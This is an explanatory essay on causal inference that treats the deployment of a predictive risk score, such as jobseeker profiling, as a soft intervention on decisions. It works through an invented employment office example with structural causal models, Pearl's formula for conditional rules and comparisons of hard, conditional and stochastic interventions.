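# Soft interventions as a model of deploying a predictive model

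## What changes in a population when a predictive model begins to score it?

In causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the consequences of actions, an intervention is a change in how some variable comes about. A soft intervention gives the variable a new distribution, which may still depend on other variables. An organisation makes this kind of change when it adopts a predictive model and its staff begin to see the model's predictions as they decide cases, or leave the decision to a fixed rule based on those predictions. Such changes are now common in public services, hospitals and courts.

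A predictive model here takes recorded facts about a person and returns an estimate of some future event. Public employment services are typical users. According to the OECD's *Statistical profiling in public employment services*, their profiling tools predict how likely a jobseeker is to become long-term unemployed, so that services can direct more costly and intensive help to those most at risk. In Germany, long-term unemployment begins at twelve months. The recorded facts can include employment histories, benefits received, spells of unemployment, past training and demographic details, as in the German records of 274,515 jobseekers used in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025).

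### Features, score, decision and outcome

The features X are what the organisation knows about a person when it decides. The score R is the model's output for that person, usually an estimate of the outcome's probability among people with the same features. The decision D is what the organisation then does, such as offering a training course. The outcome Y is what happens to the person afterwards.

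The decision is often overlooked, perhaps because tests of predictive accuracy need only X, R and Y. But Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* that a score affects the outcome only through decisions, and the same score can lead to quite different ones. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions*, describe two employment services that predict long-term unemployment. In Flanders, caseworkers and their managers use the scores to decide whom to contact first, starting with those at highest risk. The Austrian service planned to sort jobseekers into three groups and concentrate support on the middle one, on the view that programmes do little for people whose prospects are very good or very bad. A jobseeker with a very high score would therefore be among the first contacted in Flanders but would get limited support in Austria.

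A score can also change nothing. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot study that randomised which caseworkers had access to a tool recommending programmes for their clients, and the caseworkers largely ignored it.

A decision rule is the function or distribution that turns a person's features, or score, into a decision. Many rules are thresholds, which give everyone with a score above some number the same treatment. Raji and colleagues add a stage between score and decision, which they call assessment, because a "high risk" label may page a nurse or flag a student without determining what anyone does next. A decision rule in the broad sense covers both steps.

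### An invented employment office

Suppose an employment office registers 1,000 jobseekers. Half have a long gap in their employment history (X = 1) and half do not (X = 0). Caseworkers decide who gets a place on a training course (D = 1). They give places to 40% of the people without a long gap and 20% of the people with one. A year later, the office records who is still unemployed (Y = 1).

| Long employment gap | Training | Jobseekers | Still unemployed after a year | Share |
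|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (X = 0) | No (D = 0) | 300 | 90 | 0.30 |
| No (X = 0) | Yes (D = 1) | 200 | 50 | 0.25 |
| Yes (X = 1) | No (D = 0) | 400 | 240 | 0.60 |
| Yes (X = 1) | Yes (D = 1) | 100 | 40 | 0.40 |
| Everyone | | 1,000 | 420 | 0.42 |

The numbers are made up but plausible. Zezulka and Genin analyse Swiss administrative data collected in 2003, in which 43.6% of the women and 39.7% of the men became long-term unemployed. They estimate that the most effective programmes lowered that risk by about 11 percentage points on average, while job-search and employment programmes raised it by two or three.

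The office now fits a predictive model to its records. The model's only input is whether a person has a long employment gap, so it gives only two scores, 0.28 for people without a long gap (140 of 500 were still unemployed) and 0.56 for people with one (280 of 500). Management sets the threshold for training at 0.5, so everyone with a long gap will go to training and nobody else will. The model is deployed when its scores begin to influence decisions, which here is the day the rule takes effect. The rule changes how many people are trained as well as who they are, since caseworkers sent 300 of every 1,000 jobseekers to training and 500 will go under the rule.

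### Why the training data describe the old way of deciding

The score of 0.56 depends on the caseworkers as well as on the jobseekers. It is an average of two rates, 0.60 for the untrained and 0.40 for the trained, and the weights in that average are the caseworkers' habits:

0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.56

A neighbouring office might have the same kind of jobseekers but never offer training to anyone with a long gap. If caseworkers in the first office chose whom to offer training more or less at random among people with the same X, the neighbouring office would record a rate of 0.60 for this group. A model fitted to its records would give an identical person a higher score than a model fitted to the first office's records.

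Each record holds only the outcome that followed the decision actually taken, so the outcome under the other decision is missing for every person. If a model predicts Y from X alone, using records pooled across all past decisions, its predictions therefore depend on the mix of decisions that was customary at the time. Liu and colleagues call such models brittle because that mix can change, for example when a pilot programme ends or grows. Their main example comes from criminal justice. Pretrial services and bail reforms can reduce rearrests, and a model fitted to records from before the reforms will then overstate the risk that defendants pose today. Koepke and Robinson call the results "zombie predictions".

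Sometimes the old decision makes the outcome unobservable. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have come to court if released. The employment office does not have this problem, because it observes an outcome for everyone.

Deployment itself then shifts the mixture, by design. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) points out that the usual formulation of machine learning assumes a data-generating process that no model's predictions can affect. It calls the influence of a prediction on the thing it predicts performativity. For example, drivers who see a forecast of light traffic on a route switch to that route and fill it up. In the employment office, a high score will now bring a training place, and if the training works, some of the people predicted to stay unemployed will find jobs.

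### Structural causal models

To reason about a change in decisions, one needs a description of the population in which the way of deciding is a separate part. A structural causal model provides one. It is a set of equations, one per variable, each stating how the variable's direct causes and some unobserved factors produce it. For the employment office there are three:

X = f₁(U₁)

D = f₂(X, U₂)

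Y = f₃(X, D, U₃)

The U terms stand for everything outside the model that affects its variables, such as a caseworker's mood or a chance conversation with an employer. Each U can be, for example, a random number between 0 and 1. The second equation sets D = 1 if U₂ is below 0.40 for a person without a long gap, or below 0.20 for a person with one. The third sets Y = 1 if U₃ is below the relevant share in the table. A jobseeker with a long gap, a U₂ of 0.35 and a U₃ of 0.50 gets no training, because 0.35 is above 0.20, and is still unemployed after a year, because 0.50 is below 0.60. If this model is right, training would have got her into work, because her threshold would have been 0.40.

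A mechanism is any one of these equations, or the conditional distribution it implies for a variable given its direct causes. The caseworkers' mechanism is the pair of rates 40% and 20%.

A causal graph shows each variable's direct causes but not the functions that relate them. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. In the office, arrows run from X to D, from X to Y and from D to Y. The graph is acyclic, meaning that no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. The missing arrows matter most, because each one rules out a direct effect, while an arrow that is present only allows for one, as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) explain in *Causal Inference*. The model computes the score R from X, so an arrow runs from X to R. Before deployment no arrow leaves R, because nobody acts on it.

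The graph also gives a way of breaking up the joint distribution, meaning the table of probabilities for every combination of values. It splits into one conditional distribution per variable, each given that variable's direct causes:

P(X, D, Y) = P(X) × P(D | X) × P(Y | X, D)

The probability that a jobseeker has a long gap, receives training and is still unemployed a year later is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04, which matches the 40 people in the fourth row of the table.

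The same distribution can be split in other ways, such as starting with the outcome and writing P(Y) × P(X | Y) × P(D | X, Y). The result is again 0.04, because 420 in 1,000 are unemployed after a year, 280 of those 420 have a long gap, and 40 of those 280 had training. But none of these factors corresponds to anything that happens in the office. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) compares the two kinds of split using weather stations, where altitude affects temperature. Austria and Switzerland have stations at different altitudes, so their joint distributions of altitude and temperature differ, but the distribution of temperature at a given altitude should be nearly the same in both. Someone who factorises in the causal order can therefore reuse that factor in the other country, whereas neither factor carries over in the reverse order, with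 altitude given temperature.

The comparison assumes autonomy, also called modularity or the independence of mechanisms, which means that changing one mechanism leaves the others as they were. If autonomy holds in the employment office, changing P(D | X) does not affect P(X) or P(Y | X, D). In the outcome-first split, the same change in practice could alter all three factors. Autonomy is an empirical claim that can be false. Wang and colleagues mention treatments that alter people's behaviour in ways the model leaves out, or that change how the outcome is measured.

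### Hidden common causes

Of the 300 jobseekers who had training, 90 were still unemployed after a year, a rate of 0.30, compared with 0.47 among the 700 who had none. This 17-point difference is a poor measure of how much training helps anyone. The difference is 5 points among people without a long employment gap and 20 points among people with one, and the average over the whole population is 12.5. The overall comparison gives a larger figure than this average because caseworkers favoured people without long gaps, who were more likely to find work anyway. The employment gap is a common cause of the training decision and the outcome, but the office records it, so an analyst can compare trained and untrained people within each group.

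A common cause becomes a problem when it is missing from the records. In Wang and colleagues' example of job training, motivation is one such factor, because motivated people may be more likely both to enrol and to find work whether or not they enrol. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives a case where a doctor's habits can produce the same pattern. If the doctor gives expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to healthy patients, the expensive treatments will be associated with worse results even when both kinds work equally well. In this case, anyone who can see how ill the patients were can correct for it.

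A hidden common cause could badly mislead the office about the 500 jobseekers with long gaps. Suppose caseworkers talked to each of them and gave the 100 training places to the keenest. Suppose also that the course is useless, and that keen people have a 0.40 chance of still being unemployed after a year while the rest have a 0.60 chance. The office would then record exactly the table above, and no analysis of those records alone could show whether the course works. In the equations, a hidden common cause makes U₂ and U₃ dependent. In the graph, it is an extra, unobserved node with arrows into both D and Y. Many structural causal models rule it out by requiring the unobserved factors to be independent of one another. That is a strong requirement for human decisions, since caseworkers meet their clients and notice things that aren't recorded in any database.

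### Before and after deployment

The pre-deployment distribution is the joint distribution of features, decisions and outcomes while caseworkers follow their existing practice. The post-deployment distribution is the joint distribution of the same variables once the rule is in force. Zezulka and Genin draw a graph for each, and only the second has an arrow from the score to the decision. In the employment office, the share of people in training will fall from 40% to zero among those without a long gap and rise from 20% to 100% among those with one. Management knows these figures in advance because it wrote the rule. The decision can affect the outcome, so the distribution of outcomes may change too, but the office has no records of that yet.

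A textbook hard intervention would set the decision to the same value for everyone. The office's rule is a soft intervention because it treats people differently according to X.

When caseworkers made the decisions, 42% of jobseekers were still unemployed after a year. Before the rule takes effect, the office wants to know what that percentage will become, and what it must assume about jobseekers, caseworkers and courses to calculate it from existing records.

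## How does a soft intervention differ from a hard one?

A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. For example, do(D = 1) would mean that the employment office sends all 1,000 jobseekers to training, whatever their employment history. Organisations seldom act this way. *A Calculus for Stochastic Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2020) uses smoking as an example. An analyst may be able to predict the rate of lung cancer in a society where nobody smokes, but no government is likely to bring that society about. Governments raise cigarette taxes or tighten the rules on underage smoking, and some people still smoke afterwards, partly for the same reasons as before.

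A soft intervention can replace the mechanism with any new function or conditional distribution. A constant is a function that ignores its inputs, so under this definition hard interventions are a special case of soft ones. Some authors define soft interventions more narrowly.

### Four kinds of intervention

Correa and Bareinboim use a regime indicator, σ, to label the mechanism that currently produces a variable. In the office, σ could stand for the caseworkers' practice, for an order to train everyone or for the new rule. P(Y = 1; σ) is then the share of jobseekers still unemployed after a year when that mechanism is in force. A semicolon precedes σ because it is not a random variable. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2013) describes it as having "the logical status of a parameter", and its value determines which joint distribution applies.

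Correa and Bareinboim list four types of intervention. Applied to the training decision D, they are as follows.

| Type | New mechanism | Distribution of D | Arrows into D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | None: the old one stays | P(D given its direct causes), as before | Unchanged |
| Atomic (hard) | A constant d′ | D = d′ with probability 1 | All removed |
| Conditional | A function g of some observed variables | D = g(those variables) with probability 1 | One from each variable that g uses |
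| Stochastic | A chosen distribution P* | P*(D given some observed variables) | One from each variable that P* uses |

The caseworkers' existing practice is the idle regime. The office's planned rule is a conditional intervention, with g equal to 1 for people with a long employment gap and 0 for everyone else. A lottery that gave places to 80% of the people with long gaps and 10% of the others would be a stochastic intervention. A conditional intervention is a stochastic one in which every probability is 0 or 1.

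Correa and Bareinboim's example of a conditional intervention is an after-hours tutoring programme. Students currently choose whether to seek tutoring, and their choice depends on their motivation. Because its resources are limited, the school is considering making tutoring compulsory for students with low previous grades and offering it to nobody else. Tutoring would then depend on previous grades instead of motivation. The school's existing records were collected while tutoring was voluntary, so in those records motivation may be a common cause of tutoring and end-of-term grades.

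Their stochastic example is a policy that cuts smoking among people under 21 by 90%. In the original graph, smoking depends directly on a set of risk factors such as peer pressure and education. The policy gives smoking a new distribution:

P*(smokes | under 21, risk factors) = 0.1 × P(smokes | risk factors)

Suppose 30% of people with some combination of risk factors smoke. Under the policy, 3% of under-21s with that combination will smoke, while the figure for older people stays at 30%. A hard intervention could only have made everybody smoke or nobody smoke.

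A real action may not fit any of these descriptions. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) note in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that an action presumably counts as an intervention on a treatment only if it changes the treatment's distribution in the way the model describes and leaves other aspects of the system alone. A memo announcing the office's rule would fail the first condition if caseworkers ignored it.

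### What happens to the arrows

A hard intervention sets its target to a constant, which has no inputs, so it removes every arrow into the target. A soft intervention may keep, remove or add arrows into its target. *Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans* (Tian, 2008) redraws the graph by erasing all the arrows into the target and then drawing one from each variable that the new mechanism uses.

For the office's rule, the recipe erases the arrow from the employment gap to training and then redraws it, so the graph stays the same even though the training rates in both groups have changed. The tutoring policy removes the arrow from motivation and adds one from previous grades. The smoking policy keeps the arrow from the risk factors and adds one from age.

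Arrows from hidden factors can disappear too. Suppose caseworkers used to give training places to the keenest jobseekers, but nobody recorded keenness. There was then an arrow from keenness to training, and a rule based only on the employment gap removes it. Tian explicitly assumes that the new mechanism does not depend on any unobserved variable. This assumption is reasonable if a computer applies the rule, but much less safe if caseworkers can overrule the computer after meeting the jobseeker.

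Added arrows can change what an analyst is able to work out from existing data. In the appendix to an earlier version of their paper, Correa and Bareinboim (2019) revisit a plan with two successive treatments, a measurement taken between them, and hidden common causes. Existing data are enough to compute the outcome if the planner fixes both treatments in advance, but not if the second treatment depends on the measurement. The graphs for these two cases differ only by an arrow from the measurement to the second treatment. Judea Pearl had claimed in his textbook *Causality* that existing data were enough in the second case.

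### The effect of training and the results of the trained

P(Y = 1; σ) is the unemployment rate among all jobseekers under a given regime. P(Y = 1 | D = 1; σ) is the rate among those who had training under that regime. Under a hard intervention these are the same number, because everybody has the same value of D. If the office trained everyone, the rate would be

0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.325

and this would be the rate among the trained as well as among all jobseekers. Correa and Bareinboim describe a hard intervention as implicitly conditioning on its target, and warn that with other interventions the two quantities need not match.

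Under the office's rule, the 500 people with long employment gaps are now the ones trained, and their rate is 0.40. This is worse than the 0.325 under do(D = 1) because the rule trains only people with long gaps. The rate among all jobseekers is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.35.

These calculations treat the caseworkers' past choices as random among people with the same X. If caseworkers had instead picked the most eager of those people, the office's table would not support any of these figures.

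The gap between the two quantities could easily mislead management. The course helps both groups, but once the rule is in force, 40% of the trained will still be unemployed after a year, compared with 30% of the untrained. Someone who looked only at these percentages would conclude that the course does harm. When caseworkers chose the trainees, the same comparison exaggerated the course's benefit. Only the way of choosing trainees differs between the two periods; the course and the jobseekers are the same.

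A randomised trial avoids the problem. Correa and Bareinboim treat it as a stochastic intervention in which everyone has the same chance of treatment, for example one half. If the office tossed a coin for each jobseeker, the rate would be 0.325 among the trained and 0.45 among the untrained, apart from chance variation. These are the values under do(D = 1) and do(D = 0), because the result of a coin toss doesn't depend on the person. The rate among all jobseekers would be 0.3875, halfway between the two.

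### A conditional rule as an average of hard interventions

The coin toss and the office's rule both train half of the jobseekers, yet the unemployment rate is 0.3875 in one case and 0.35 in the other. The difference follows from a formula in Pearl (1994), *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*. For a rule g that sets the decision according to X, it is:

P(Y = y; D = g(X)) = Σₓ P(Y = y | do(D = g(x)), X = x) × P(X = x)

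The derivation has three steps:

1. Divide the population into groups with the same value of X. The overall rate is the average of the group rates, weighted by the size of each group.
2. Within a group, the rule gives everyone the same decision. For that group the rule is therefore a hard intervention, and the group's rate is the one that this hard intervention would produce in it.
3. The rule does not alter the sizes of the groups, so the weights are the ones already in the records.

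In the office, the rule amounts to do(D = 0) for the 500 people without long gaps and do(D = 1) for the 500 people with them. The average of 0.30 and 0.40 is 0.35.

A conditional rule is thus an average of hard interventions within each group, not a mixture of population-wide ones. Applying do(D = 1) to a random share of all jobseekers and do(D = 0) to the rest can only give a rate between 0.325 and 0.45. Assigning 500 places at random gives 0.3875, and the office would need 800 places to reach 0.35.

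| Who gets training | Type | Places | Rate among all jobseekers | Rate among the trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' choice | Idle | 300 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Nobody | Atomic | 0 | 0.45 | – |
| Everyone | Atomic | 1,000 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| A random half | Stochastic | 500 | 0.3875 | 0.325 |
| Everyone with a long gap | Conditional | 500 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Everyone without a long gap | Conditional | 500 | 0.425 | 0.25 |

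The bottom two rows have the same number of places on the same course, but 75 more people per 1,000 remain unemployed when the places go to people without long gaps. The people trained in that case look far more successful, with an unemployment rate of 0.25, because most of them would have found work anyway.

The result of a conditional rule can fall outside the range between the two hard interventions. Suppose the course were slightly harmful for people without long gaps and raised their rate from 0.30 to 0.35. Training everyone would then give an overall rate of 0.375 and training nobody would give 0.45, while the office's rule would give 0.35, which is lower than any random mixture of the two could achieve. Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti (2006), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments*, note more generally that when a treatment's effect varies with other variables, the best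 strategy will typically have to be conditional.

Pearl's formula for a stochastic rule averages over the possible decisions as well as over the groups:

P(Y = y; σ) = Σₓ Σ_d P(Y = y | do(D = d), X = x) × P*(d | x) × P(X = x)

Under the lottery that trains 80% of the people with long gaps and 10% of the others, the rate is 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.44 for people with long gaps and 0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.295 for the others. The overall rate is the average of the two, 0.3675. Correa and Bareinboim's solution to the smoking problem has the same form. They weight the rate of lung cancer for each combination of smoking, age and risk factors by the new probability of smoking given age and risk factors, and then by how common that combination of age and risk factors is in the population.

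The third step of the derivation holds only if the variables that the rule uses are not effects of the decision, since otherwise the decision would change the sizes of the groups. An employment gap that the office records at registration meets this condition. But if the office updated its records every month and counted a completed course as the end of a gap, training would move people from X = 1 to X = 0, and the original half-and-half weights would be wrong. Pearl mentions a related problem in planning, where an action may destroy the conditions that prompted it, and says that such cases need a graph with a separate variable for each point in time. In the office's case, the gap at registration and the gap six months later would be two variables.

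### Where the terms come from

The idea of replacing one equation in a system with a constant predates causal graphs, and Correa and Bareinboim trace it to a 1943 paper by the economist Trygve Haavelmo. Pearl calls this an atomic intervention in a 1994 paper. He represents it by giving the target variable an extra direct cause, whose value is either "idle" or an instruction to set the target to some constant. Near the end of the paper, he discusses conditional actions and stochastic policies, which the averaging formula covers.

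Statisticians working with Philip Dawid developed the extra cause into the regime indicator, which is non-random, whereas Pearl's version could have an arbitrary probability distribution. In an example in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020), the indicator has three values, for treating everyone, treating nobody and leaving things alone. Data from the third regime help in choosing between the other two only if someone can justify assumptions that connect the three distributions. Didelez and colleagues, who credit the idea of the indicator to Pearl, had already set out all four types in 2006, under the names observational, atomic, conditional and random. One of their examples is a doctor who sets a drug's dose by the patient's age and sex according to a fixed plan. Tian used the same four types in 2008. Correa and Bareinboim added the σ-calculus, a set of inference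 rules for working out the effects of such interventions from a graph.

The terms "hard" and "soft" became common in a different line of research, on how to discover an unknown causal graph by experiment. *Varieties of causal intervention* (Korb et al., 2004) distinguished independent from dependent interventions. *Interventions and Causal Inference* (Eberhardt and Scheines, 2006) called the two kinds structural and parametric, and placed them at the ends of a continuum from harder to softer. A structural intervention completely determines the distribution of its target and breaks all the other arrows into it, as when a coin toss assigns patients to a drug or a placebo. A parametric intervention changes the target's conditional distribution but leaves its existing causes in place.

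Eberhardt and Scheines illustrate the difference with income. An experimenter could in principle assign incomes at random, but that would be enormously expensive, and leaving some people with too little to live on would be unethical. Adding $10,000 a year to what each person already earns is a parametric intervention, because education and family background still affect the total. They also cite John Campbell's argument that structural interventions on mental states are impossible. An experimenter can get someone to believe something, but cannot make the belief independent of everything else the person believes and has experienced.

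Leaving arrows in place helps when discovering a graph, because an experiment that breaks an arrow cannot detect it. Eberhardt and Scheines compare how many experiments are enough to find the causal structure among N variables when the experimenter can intervene on several at once. If there are no hidden common causes, structural interventions can require up to log₂(N) + 1 experiments, which is five for 16 variables, while parametric interventions need only one. However, that single experiment requires more statistical tests and larger samples.

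### Two meanings of "soft"

In this line of research, an intervention is called soft only if the target keeps its original causes. *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2019) defines a soft intervention as one that adds a new cause to the existing ones, and a hard intervention as one that replaces the existing causes with the new one. Under these definitions, neither kind is more general than the other. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (2023) likewise says that soft interventions remove no edges from the graph, while hard ones remove all the edges into the target.

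The broader meaning of "soft intervention", in which the new mechanism can have any inputs or none, is also well established. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), "Soft interventions generalize hard interventions", and a hard intervention is a constant soft one. In *Computational Identifiability*, Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026) count all four of Correa and Bareinboim's types as soft, including the idle one.

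Whether an ordinary case counts as hard or soft can depend on the definition. A randomised trial is a hard intervention for Eberhardt and Scheines, because treatment depends only on a coin toss. In the broad usage it is a stochastic intervention and therefore soft. The tutoring policy is soft in the broad sense but neither hard nor soft in the narrow sense, because it discards an old cause but still depends on the student's grades. The office's rule is soft on either definition if caseworkers used only the employment gap. If they also considered keenness, the rule removes one of the original causes and is soft only in the broad sense.

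The other names are no more reliable. *D'ya like DAGs?* (2021), a survey of methods for learning causal graphs, lists "perfect", "structural", "atomic" and "deterministic" as alternatives to "hard", and "imperfect" and "parametric" as alternatives to "soft". But a hard intervention can be random, as in a randomised trial, and a conditional rule can be deterministic without being hard. *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions* (2021) counts the do-operator, which Eberhardt and Scheines would call structural, as a parametric intervention, and uses "structural" for interventions that change which causal links exist. What any of these words means in a new paper therefore depends on which arrows the author allows to change. The broad meaning is more practical for studying deployed models, because an organisation can choose the inputs to its new rule without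 regard to what its staff used before.

### Related families in statistics

Statisticians study several similar kinds of intervention under other names. Under a modified treatment policy, a treatment's new value depends on the value it would have taken without intervention. de Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, call these modified-value policies and stress that the dependence on the original value matters. Shift interventions, the simplest case, add a constant to the original value, as with the extra $10,000 of income. *Near-Optimal Multi-Perturbation Experimental Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2021) uses the same idea and gives a biological example of a soft intervention, gene knockdown, which reduces a gene's activity without switching it off. Incremental propensity-score interventions raise or lower each person's odds of treatment.

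A modified treatment policy can look identical to a stochastic intervention in the records and still select different people. Suppose caseworkers chose 100 of the 500 people with long gaps for training, as before, and the office then gave places to a random half of the other 400. This would train 300 of the 500, and a lottery that gave each person a 60% chance would train about as many. But if the caseworkers' 100 choices were the keenest jobseekers, the first policy would train all of them and the lottery only about 60. The lottery removes the arrow from keenness to training, which the modified treatment policy keeps.

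## How is the deployment of a model written as an intervention?

To write a deployment as an intervention, an analyst chooses which variable gets a new mechanism, what that mechanism takes as input, and how its output is distributed. The employment office's announcement that everyone scoring above 0.5 will go to training identifies the variable as training assignment and the input as the score. If caseworkers still make the final decision, the announcement doesn't determine how assignments are distributed.

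### The score, the decision or both

Deployment gives the decision a new equation:

Before: D = f₂(X, U₂)

After: D = 1 if R ≥ 0.5, and D = 0 otherwise

R is 0.56 for people with a long employment gap and 0.28 for everyone else, so the second equation reduces to D = X. This is a soft intervention on D that takes X as its input and no longer depends on the score directly. Two different models can therefore produce the same intervention. The neighbouring office, which never trains people with long gaps, would have a model that gives them 0.60 and everyone else between 0.25 and 0.30. With a threshold of 0.5, that model would send the same people to training.

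The first deployment of a model intervenes on the decision D, whereas replacing the model later intervenes only on the score R if staff go on treating scores as before. The replacement changes the equation for R and leaves the equation that turns R into D unchanged. An office that introduces a new model and a new threshold on the same day intervenes on both R and D.

The score also needs its own variable if it can affect the outcome other than through the decision. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, mention the Pygmalion effect, in which high expectations of people improve their performance. A jobseeker who saw her score of 0.56 might lose heart and apply for fewer jobs, whether or not she got a training place, and an intervention on D alone would not represent this effect.

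### What the new rule may use

The new rule need not use the same information as the old decision-makers. *Fair Multiple Decision Making Through Soft Interventions* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) allows any inputs that are not effects of the decision. In its example, a city that has allocated police by location and race deploys a classifier that uses only location. This removes the arrow from race to the allocation, but race still matters indirectly because it is associated with where people live.

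The model can't use effects of the decision as inputs, partly because they happen after it. The number of days someone attended a course may predict unemployment very well in old records, but nobody knows it on the day a new jobseeker registers.

The equations can also have no solution, or more than one. Suppose the office trains exactly the people who have no course certificate (C = 0), and exactly the people who take the course get a certificate. Then D = 1 − C and C = D, and no values satisfy both equations. If the office instead trained only people with a certificate, the equations would be D = C and C = D. These have two solutions, and the equations don't determine which one holds. The office can use a certificate from an earlier course without this problem, because that certificate is a separate variable with an earlier date.

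The office fitted the model to the decisions and outcomes of earlier jobseekers. For a new jobseeker, the model is a fixed function of X, so her score does not depend on her own D or Y and is not circular.

### Rules that people follow only sometimes

An automatic threshold rule is deterministic. For example, Zezulka and Genin write a simple version of the Austrian plan as a rule that gives support to exactly those people whose scores lie between a lower and an upper limit.

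A shortage of places can make even an automatic rule stochastic. Suppose the office still has only 300 places. The 500 people with long gaps all score 0.56, so the office draws lots among them, and each has a 60% chance of getting a place. The unemployment rate is then 0.39. Under the original plan, better targeting of the existing places therefore lowers the rate from 0.42 to 0.39, and the 200 extra places lower it from 0.39 to 0.35.

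Human discretion is a more common source of randomness, since agencies usually adopt risk scores to support their staff and not to replace them. Let p₁ be the share of people with long gaps whom the caseworkers train after deployment, and p₀ the share of the others. On the assumption that past choices were random among people with the same X, the unemployment rate is

0.45 − 0.10 × p₁ − 0.025 × p₀

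The rate is 0.45 when no one is trained. Training lowers the rate by 20 points in one group and 5 in the other, and each group is half the population, which gives the two coefficients.

| How caseworkers respond to the scores | p₁ | p₀ | Places | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.20 | 0.40 | 300 | 0.42 |
| Half follow the rule, half ignore it | 0.60 | 0.20 | 400 | 0.385 |
| Mostly follow the rule | 0.80 | 0.10 | 450 | 0.3675 |
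| Always follow the rule | 1.00 | 0.00 | 500 | 0.35 |
| Train all high scorers, treat the rest as before | 1.00 | 0.40 | 700 | 0.34 |
| Give up on high scorers, treat the rest as before | 0.00 | 0.40 | 200 | 0.44 |

The model and its accuracy on the old records are the same in every row. The values of p₁ and p₀ are a conjecture about what caseworkers will do, and neither the model's code nor its training data determines them. Zezulka and Genin write that the new allocation probabilities "cannot be directly estimated" in advance, though a concrete proposal for using the scores can support a reasonable guess. Under the formula, an error of ten percentage points in p₁ shifts the forecast by one point, and the same error in p₀ shifts it by a quarter of a point.

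Even correct values of p₁ and p₀ may not be enough to predict the unemployment rate, because it also depends on whom the caseworkers exempt. Suppose the course harms nobody. Then, of the 500 people with long gaps, 200 will stay unemployed whether or not they are trained, 200 will find work either way, and 100 will find work only if they are trained. If caseworkers overrule the computer for 100 of the 500, p₁ is 0.80 whichever 100 they exempt. If they choose at random, the group's unemployment rate is 0.44. If they exempt only people who would find work anyway, it is 0.40, the same as if all 500 were trained. If they exempt exactly the 100 whom the course would have helped, it is 0.60.

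A stochastic intervention that depends only on X describes the random case. The other two cases need an input that the office does not record. Zezulka and Genin rule out such inputs by assumption, as Tian does.

The simulation of Swiss programmes uses two extreme assumptions about how caseworkers assign people, rather than a single guess. It first ranks jobseekers by a priority list. The Flemish version runs from the highest risk to the lowest, and the Austrian version starts with people between the 30th and 70th percentiles of risk. Each person in turn then gets either the most effective programme that still has room or a random one. The random version is plausible because studies in Switzerland, Belgium and Germany found that past assignment did about as well as random assignment. Still, results could fall outside this range if caseworkers ignored the list or matched people to programmes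 worse than chance would. A pilot is a better guide. The Swiss canton of Freiburg ran one from 2012 to 2014, giving caseworkers estimates of how long each person would be unemployed.

### Adding an arrow from score to decision

Hu and colleagues write the deployment of a classifier h as do(h), a soft intervention on the decision D. This is the most compact notation, because the score needs no variable and the new decision rule replaces the old one in the factorised distribution. It also extends easily to several classifiers deployed at once. It best suits automated decisions, where the classifier and a threshold fully determine D.

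*Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (Zezulka and Genin, 2023), an earlier workshop paper, describes deployment as a structural intervention that adds a causal path from the score to the decision. It contrasts this with hard interventions, which remove arrows. (Eberhardt and Scheines use "structural intervention" for the kind that removes arrows.) The contrast is correct, but a soft intervention in the broad sense can also add arrows. For example, under the definition in *Counterfactuals for the Future* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2022), it can introduce an equation such as D = f(X, R, U′), in which caseworkers consider the score along with everything else.

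Because R is computed from X, drawing the extra arrow does not change the joint distribution of X, D and Y. The arrow separates the model from the way staff respond to it, so an analyst can change one and hold the other fixed. In their later study, Zezulka and Genin held the allocation rules fixed and ran three versions of a risk score through them. One was unconstrained, one had roughly the same distribution for women and men, and one was meant to identify equal shares of the women and the men who would become long-term unemployed. Both constrained versions led to a larger gender gap in long-term unemployment. They tended to understate women's risk, which left about as many places in effective programmes for men as for women.

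### Setting the prediction itself

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues intervene on the prediction, which they call Ŷ and which corresponds to R here. Their central quantity is the expected outcome for a person with features x if the prediction for that person is set to ŷ:

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

This is a hard intervention, but it applies to one kind of person at a time. To forecast the effect of a new model, the analyst sets ŷ to that model's prediction for x and averages over the population:

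Σₓ M(x, f_new(x)) × P(X = x)

Pearl's formula for a conditional rule has the same form, with a decision in place of the prediction. Setting each person's prediction by a hard intervention is therefore a soft intervention on the population as a whole.

Setting a prediction differs from observing one. We can infer from a jobseeker's score of 0.56 that she has a long employment gap, but typing 0.56 into her file changes her chances of training without changing her work history.

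Suppose caseworkers train 80% of the people with high scores and 10% of those with low scores, whatever their employment history. Then M takes four values:

| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Long gap | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| No long gap | 0.26 | 0.295 |

The office's model gives high scores to people with long gaps and low scores to the others, so the forecast is again 0.3675, the average of 0.44 and 0.295. A model that gave everyone a high score would produce an average of 0.35, but it would require 800 places.

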